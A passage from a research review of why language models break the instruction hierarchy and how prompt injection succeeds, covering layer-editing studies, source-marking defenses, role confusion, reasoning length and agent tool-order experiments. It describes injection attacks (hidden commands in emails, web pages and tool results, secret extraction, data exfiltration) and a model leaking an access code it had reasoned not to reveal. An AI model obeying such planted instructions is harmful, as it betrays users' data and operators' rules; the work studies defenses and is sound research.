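A model that breaks the instruction hierarchy may have overlooked an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or ranked them correctly but still responded wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, call these failures of identification, resolution and realization. To tell them apart, they had a language model read the reasoning before each failed response and find the first step that went wrong. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction.

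Failures generally became more common as more text separated the conflicting instructions, and in some models the causes changed too. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed on formatting rules with no text between the instructions, it had mostly ranked them wrongly. As the separation grew, its reasoning increasingly omitted or misstated a relevant instruction. Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. On safety rules, Qwen's failures were still mostly ranking errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed by not carrying out the right decision it had reached in its reasoning. These diagnoses depend on what the models wrote, and an instruction can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning.

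Kariyappa and Suh also tested Gemma-4-31B with a system message that included a rule to respond only in English, and a final user request to rewrite the previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. Yet when asked in a separate prompt whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model detected the conflict almost perfectly at every distance.

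The model could therefore still retrieve the English rule after eight exchanges. The detection prompt tells the model to look for rules and compare them with the request, whereas an ordinary request for French doesn't. Models can also notice a conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied instructions of equal authority and found that models often didn't mention the conflict while doing the task, but acknowledged it when asked directly.

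Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two checks. The first, which reads the input while the model is answering, lengthened the median response time by 17 percent. The second, which reviews the finished draft, lengthened it by 48 percent.

### Late, weak or neither

Failures that become more common with distance from the instruction are the most likely to occur because the instruction takes effect in too late a layer. Lepori and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences made the correct meaning of a word emerge in later layers. Eight exchanges of unrelated conversation might delay a system instruction in the same way, but they might also weaken it, since more text competes for the same attention. To distinguish delay from weakening, researchers would have to find, at each distance, the layer where the instruction first affects the final position, then supply the instruction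 at an earlier layer without making it stronger, which none of these studies did.

One training experiment suggests that the depth at which a model receives information about a text's authority affects how well it resists planted instructions. Models usually receive this information only at the input, through special markers or a vector added to each token. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that the signal weakens in later layers, so they added a trained vector for the text's authority level at every layer. Under attacks optimized against the model, instructions planted in outside text then succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often. We would expect this if later layers had lacked the information. But repeating the signal at every layer may also make it stronger, and the experiment didn't compare it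 with an equally strong signal at the input alone.

The format conflicts that Zeng and colleagues repaired look more like weak weighting. Their method rescales the value vectors after the model has processed the prompt, so the system's instruction must already have been present in usable form. In the made-up 30-layer model, doubling the note's strength fixed every kind of failure except a passed deadline, so the success of rescaling rules out a passed deadline in most of these conflicts. It doesn't fully rule out a late start, but the results don't require one.

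Neither account explains cases where the model reaches a correct decision but fails to carry it out. In one of the safety tests, the system message contained a secret access code and a rule against revealing it, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the point that the response must not contain the access code, but the pseudocode it then wrote contained it. The rule had arrived in time and had taken priority over the user's request in the reasoning, but the model didn't apply it to its response.

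## Resistance to prompt injection

An assistant that summarizes a user's unread email reads text that anyone could have sent. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, one message contains an instruction that makes the model report an empty inbox. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hides the instruction in material the model reads while working for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model and tries to override the instructions of the company that runs it.

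In factual conflicts, the model should often let the prompt override what it learned in training. In prompt injection, the model should use the content of an email or web page as information but refuse to follow instructions in it. Suppose a web page reports that Egypt has renamed its capital and also contains a command to delete the user's files. Giving the page more weight makes the model more likely to both accept the report and carry out the command, while giving it less weight makes both less likely. Changing the weight of the whole page doesn't solve the problem because the model needs to treat the report and the command differently.

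Kariyappa and Suh measure this ability with a separation score. They insert an unrelated instruction either into the user's request, where the model should follow it, or into the data, where the model should ignore it:

$$S = \frac{\text{number followed in the request and ignored in the data}}{\text{number followed in the request}}$$

If a model follows 800 of 1,000 instructions when they are inserted in the request, and ignores 600 of those 800 when they are inserted in the data, its score is 75 percent. A model that follows hardly any instructions could also score well, so researchers also report the share it follows in the request.

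### Late control over compliance

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for the layers that control whether an injection succeeds. They told models to act as a customer service agent who discusses only one company's products, then sent messages designed to make them drop this role. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, complied with 28 percent of the attacks. For each successful attack, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted. They then recorded how often the model resisted.

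| Layer edited (of 36) | Outcomes reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 15.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% |
| 28 | 89.3% |
| 32 | 85.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% |

Across five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the edit had little effect in roughly the first 40 percent of the layers and worked best at 63 to 91 percent of the network's depth. At the best layer, it reversed 77 to 92 percent of outcomes in the main tests.

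Probes at every layer could tell attacks from harmless messages with at least 80 percent accuracy, but the early ones seem to have relied on typical attack vocabulary rather than recognizing the attack itself. When the researchers disguised attacks by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3 percent of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all.

Differences between the attacks don't fully explain the late effect. On prompts that the model complied with in some runs and resisted in others, it resisted 57 percent of the time without an edit. Inserting the average resisting state at layer 24 raised this to 93 percent, while inserting the average complying state changed it only slightly, to 54 percent. Up to layer 16, no replacement changed the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

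Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, but they don't think the model computes its decision there. Replacing only that layer's attention output, or only its MLP output, reversed 21.4 percent of outcomes, far fewer than replacing the whole state. Most of the signal must therefore have built up in earlier layers and passed through layer 24 in the residual stream.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of attack. On more natural and varied attacks from two public collections, the edit reversed only 12 percent of outcomes at its best layer, compared with about 1 percent for a random change of the same size. On two sets with more uniform wording, the edit reversed 66 and 70 percent.

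Indirect injection is a bigger problem for the late-control account. Wen and colleagues hid instructions in 600 simulated search results, and the model followed 150 of them. The edit worked best at the last layer, where it reversed 43.3 percent of these cases, but a random vector of the same size did equally well. The researchers suspect that averaging over 300 topics had mixed information about the topics with information about compliance. In a separate set of 44 cases, a cleaner average from the direct attacks reversed 95.5 percent.

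The edited model's answers in that small set were refusals. A defense against indirect injection needs to do more, because someone who asks about a search result usually wants an answer that leaves out the hidden command. The edit shows that late states can control whether a model refuses, but not that they control whether it can use a text without obeying commands hidden in it.

The result also weakens in the settings closest to current use. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the best edit reversed only 21 percent of outcomes. In agent tasks, editing a single token did no better than a random change at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that the choice spreads over many generated tokens in these cases.

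### What an edit at the last token can miss

If an experimenter replaces the last token's state at layer 8, the attack's tokens keep their original states. Attention in layers 9 to 36 can then copy information from them again, which may undo the edit. An edit at layer 24 leaves fewer layers in which this can happen.

The low rates in early layers could therefore mean that nothing in the model favors compliance yet, or that the attack's tokens already contain everything that later layers need. To tell these apart, researchers would have to edit the attack's own tokens at each layer.

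Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, provide part of such a test, though mainly in later layers. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools and encounter hidden instructions. From earlier runs, they computed a direction $d$ that points from the average state in resisted attacks to the average state in successful ones. They then reduced each state's excess along this direction:

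$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ h\cdot d - \mu\big)\,d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ in harmless runs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. In 96 runs of Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 84.4 percent of the time. Editing layer 20 at the last token before the agent's next action cut this to 31.3 percent, and editing the injected text cut it to 28.1 percent. Editing a random token had almost no effect.

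An edit to the injected text at layer 20 can affect the agent's action only through attention in later layers. Later tokens must therefore still take information from the injected text deep in the network, after layer 20, either directly or through other tokens. This makes the worry about early edits more serious.

Single edits also became less reliable in longer runs. In runs with at least three steps, attacks succeeded 38.6 percent of the time with the edit at layer 20 and 84.1 percent with the edit at layer 24. Across all 96 runs, attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time when one token was edited at layer 24, and 32.3 percent when the whole tool output was edited. A defense that monitors or edits one token at one layer could therefore miss many attacks on an agent.

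Yu and colleagues also tested whether models represent a text's role before that role affects behavior. They trained a probe to distinguish commands the user wanted carried out from commands in text the user wanted summarized. It scored 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B even when quotation marks, a possible clue, were misleading. They then swapped only the part of the model's internal state along this role direction between paired requests that needed different tools. Up to layer 16, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed 82 to 98 percent of choices.

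This looks like a delay between recognizing authority and acting on it, but the late effect may have more to do with the tool than with the role. Both requests in each pair came from the user, so they had the same authority, and the direction must also contain information about which tool to use.

### Marking where text came from

A standard transformer gives the word "delete" the same initial vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page. The model has to infer the source from surrounding markers, which can take several layers. If it starts to act on an instruction before it has identified the source, supplying the source at the first layer should help it resist prompt injection.

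*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by adding a learned vector to each token's usual one:

$$x_m = E^{\text{token}}[w_m] + E^{\text{source}}[r_m]$$

Here $w_m$ is the token and $r_m$ is its level of authority, so "delete" has a different starting vector in a web page than in a user's request.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instead rotate the vectors of all tokens that the application labels as data. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. They then train the model on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

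Models with the rotation had separation scores 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than standard models trained on the same data. The table shows the average success rate of indirect attacks across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Test | Standard model | Rotated data tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
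| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The other four models changed by at most about 5 points, and one of them got worse. The rotation lowered the success of direct attacks by about 9 points on two benchmarks and 3 on a third, and made no difference on the fourth, RuLES.

The marking itself helps protect the model. When the researchers gave the injected tokens the vectors reserved for instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed the injection almost twice as often.

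Supplying the source early isn't enough, though. Zverev and colleagues trained models with the added source vector in the same way, but they were hardly more resistant than standard models. A probe could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but its accuracy fell in later layers to about the level for standard models. With the rotation, the distinction remained clearer throughout the network. Both methods supply the source at the same layer, so the difference in their results must come from something else, such as how strong the signal remains or how easily the model can use it.

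The added vector was more useful in the experiments by Kariyappa and Suh, who trained models on examples of attacks. They compared it with special markers and with their own method, which adds a vector at every layer. Handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against any of these defenses. The table shows success rates for attacks that an algorithm optimized against each model.

| Model and training | Markers | Vector at the input | Vector at every layer |
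|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, good answers only | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, good and bad answers | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, good answers only | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, good and bad answers | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, good answers only | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, good and bad answers | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Training on pairs of good and bad answers usually made models more resistant, even though the attack algorithm had four times as many optimization steps against them. The source information entered at the same layers under both kinds of training, so much of the protection depends on how the model learns to use that information.

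*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports even lower rates. The application labels each token by its origin, and the model uses the labels to suppress untrusted text. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of one optimized attack fell from 50.71 to 1.44 percent, and that of another from 47.81 to 0.87 percent. As the paper argues, an attacker can't change a token's label by rewording the text, but the model can still follow text despite its label, and a few attacks did succeed.

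None of these experiments delayed the source information while keeping its strength constant. An experimenter could do this by introducing the same mark at layer 1, 5 or 10, training a separate model for each, and checking with probes that the mark was equally readable afterward. If the models marked at later layers were still less resistant, that would be good evidence that timing matters.

### Roles learned by shortcut

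A model can have reliable information about an instruction's source and still learn to rely on its wording instead. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained GPT-3.5 to resist user messages that try to lift the operator's restrictions. They then placed the same override in the system message, where the operator is entitled to lift its own restrictions. Before training, the model refused 100 percent of requests when the override came from the user and 74 percent when it came from the operator. After training, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 percent, respectively. The training had apparently taught it to react to the wording wherever it appeared, making it less sensitive to the source.

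In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it on attacks. The model learned to treat certain kinds of tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers mostly stayed the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to secret-extraction attacks from 33 to 96 percent.

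The improved model still used another shortcut, giving priority to text near the beginning of the prompt. In a simplified test, it resisted every attack until the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction, which cut its success rate to below 50 percent. Increasing the position numbers that the model receives for the main instruction, without changing the text, had a similar effect. Like recency, this effect concerns the order of the text, not the order of the layers. The researchers improved role separation by leaving a large gap in the position numbers between system and user text.

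Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models also infer a text's role from its style. They trained probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that only the markers differed. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent without any markers and 85 percent when they marked the whole conversation as user text.

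The same thing happened when they marked real user messages as tool output. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the messages still registered as user text with 76 to 88 percent probability. Style outweighed the markers from the early layers onward.

This is hard to explain as late arrival, because the marker comes before the text it describes and the model can read it from the first layer. The marker seems to have too little influence compared with style, which suggests that relative strength is the explanation.

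The confusion also predicts behavior. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, with the same command in different surrounding text. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. The surrounding text might separately affect the probe and the agent's behavior, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that confusion caused the leaks. The correlation did hold among attempts with the same declared source.

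### More reasoning before acting

If a model needs time to work out which instructions have authority, more written reasoning should make it more resistant to prompt injection. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found support for this in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). For many types of attack, the success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, even without training on the attacks, but there were important exceptions.

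In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They held the reasoning to a fixed length by cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped too early. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent, and its resistance to revealing secrets rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed across the models.

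The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this rule, since longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice and apply it. The improvement is consistent with the rule gaining influence during reasoning. But the test measured only whether models ignored the injected instructions, so the improvement could also reflect a growing tendency to ignore any unexpected instruction.

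The results reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to injection fell from about 90 percent with 100 tokens to under 20 percent with 16,000. Part of this is simple probability. If every token has at least a chance $p$ of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

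With $p = 0.0001$, this is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. A model may also mention an injected instruction while rejecting it. The practical risk is greater when visible reasoning can leak secrets, or when a model can use tools before it finishes reasoning.

More reasoning may also help the weakest models least. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds the most resistance to models that are already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increases the benefit. Similarly, deliberation in the diffusion model helps only when the drift is already in the right direction. The comparison is loose, because longer reasoning should do harm when the drift is in the wrong direction, whereas the paper's hypothesis is about how much reasoning helps.

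### When an agent meets the injection

For an agent, timing also includes the order in which it reads outside material. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed an injection in the result of one of the first five tools an agent might use. "Depth" in the title means position in the sequence of tools, not layer depth. GPT-4o-mini attempted the same 20 tasks for each position.

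| Position of the injection | Trials | Agent reached it | Agent followed it | Success in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second tool | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third tool | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth tool | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The drop from 60 to 0 percent comes mostly from agents that finished before they reached the injection. Every task needed at most three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth only if it made extra calls. Among agents that reached the injection, 12 of 18 followed it at the first tool, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. This could mean agents become more resistant once they have made progress on a task, but the samples are very small, and the tasks that led agents to a third tool may differ from the others.

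Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection. With the injection in the first tool, it answered 9 of the 20 requests without using any tools, so only the other 11 trials tested its resistance.

Low attack success rates can also depend on which attacks researchers try. Ye and colleagues hid standard injections in 100 web pages and tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The injections succeeded 26 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 percent of the time against the other models. A new attack succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time against every model. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached 100 percent success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

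These figures are for models from 2025, not current frontier systems. The evidence about layers comes from even smaller models. Wen and colleagues edited models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues edited ones with 1.5 to 9 billion. Outside researchers can measure how often a closed model follows an injection, but they can't edit its internal states to find where resistance fails.
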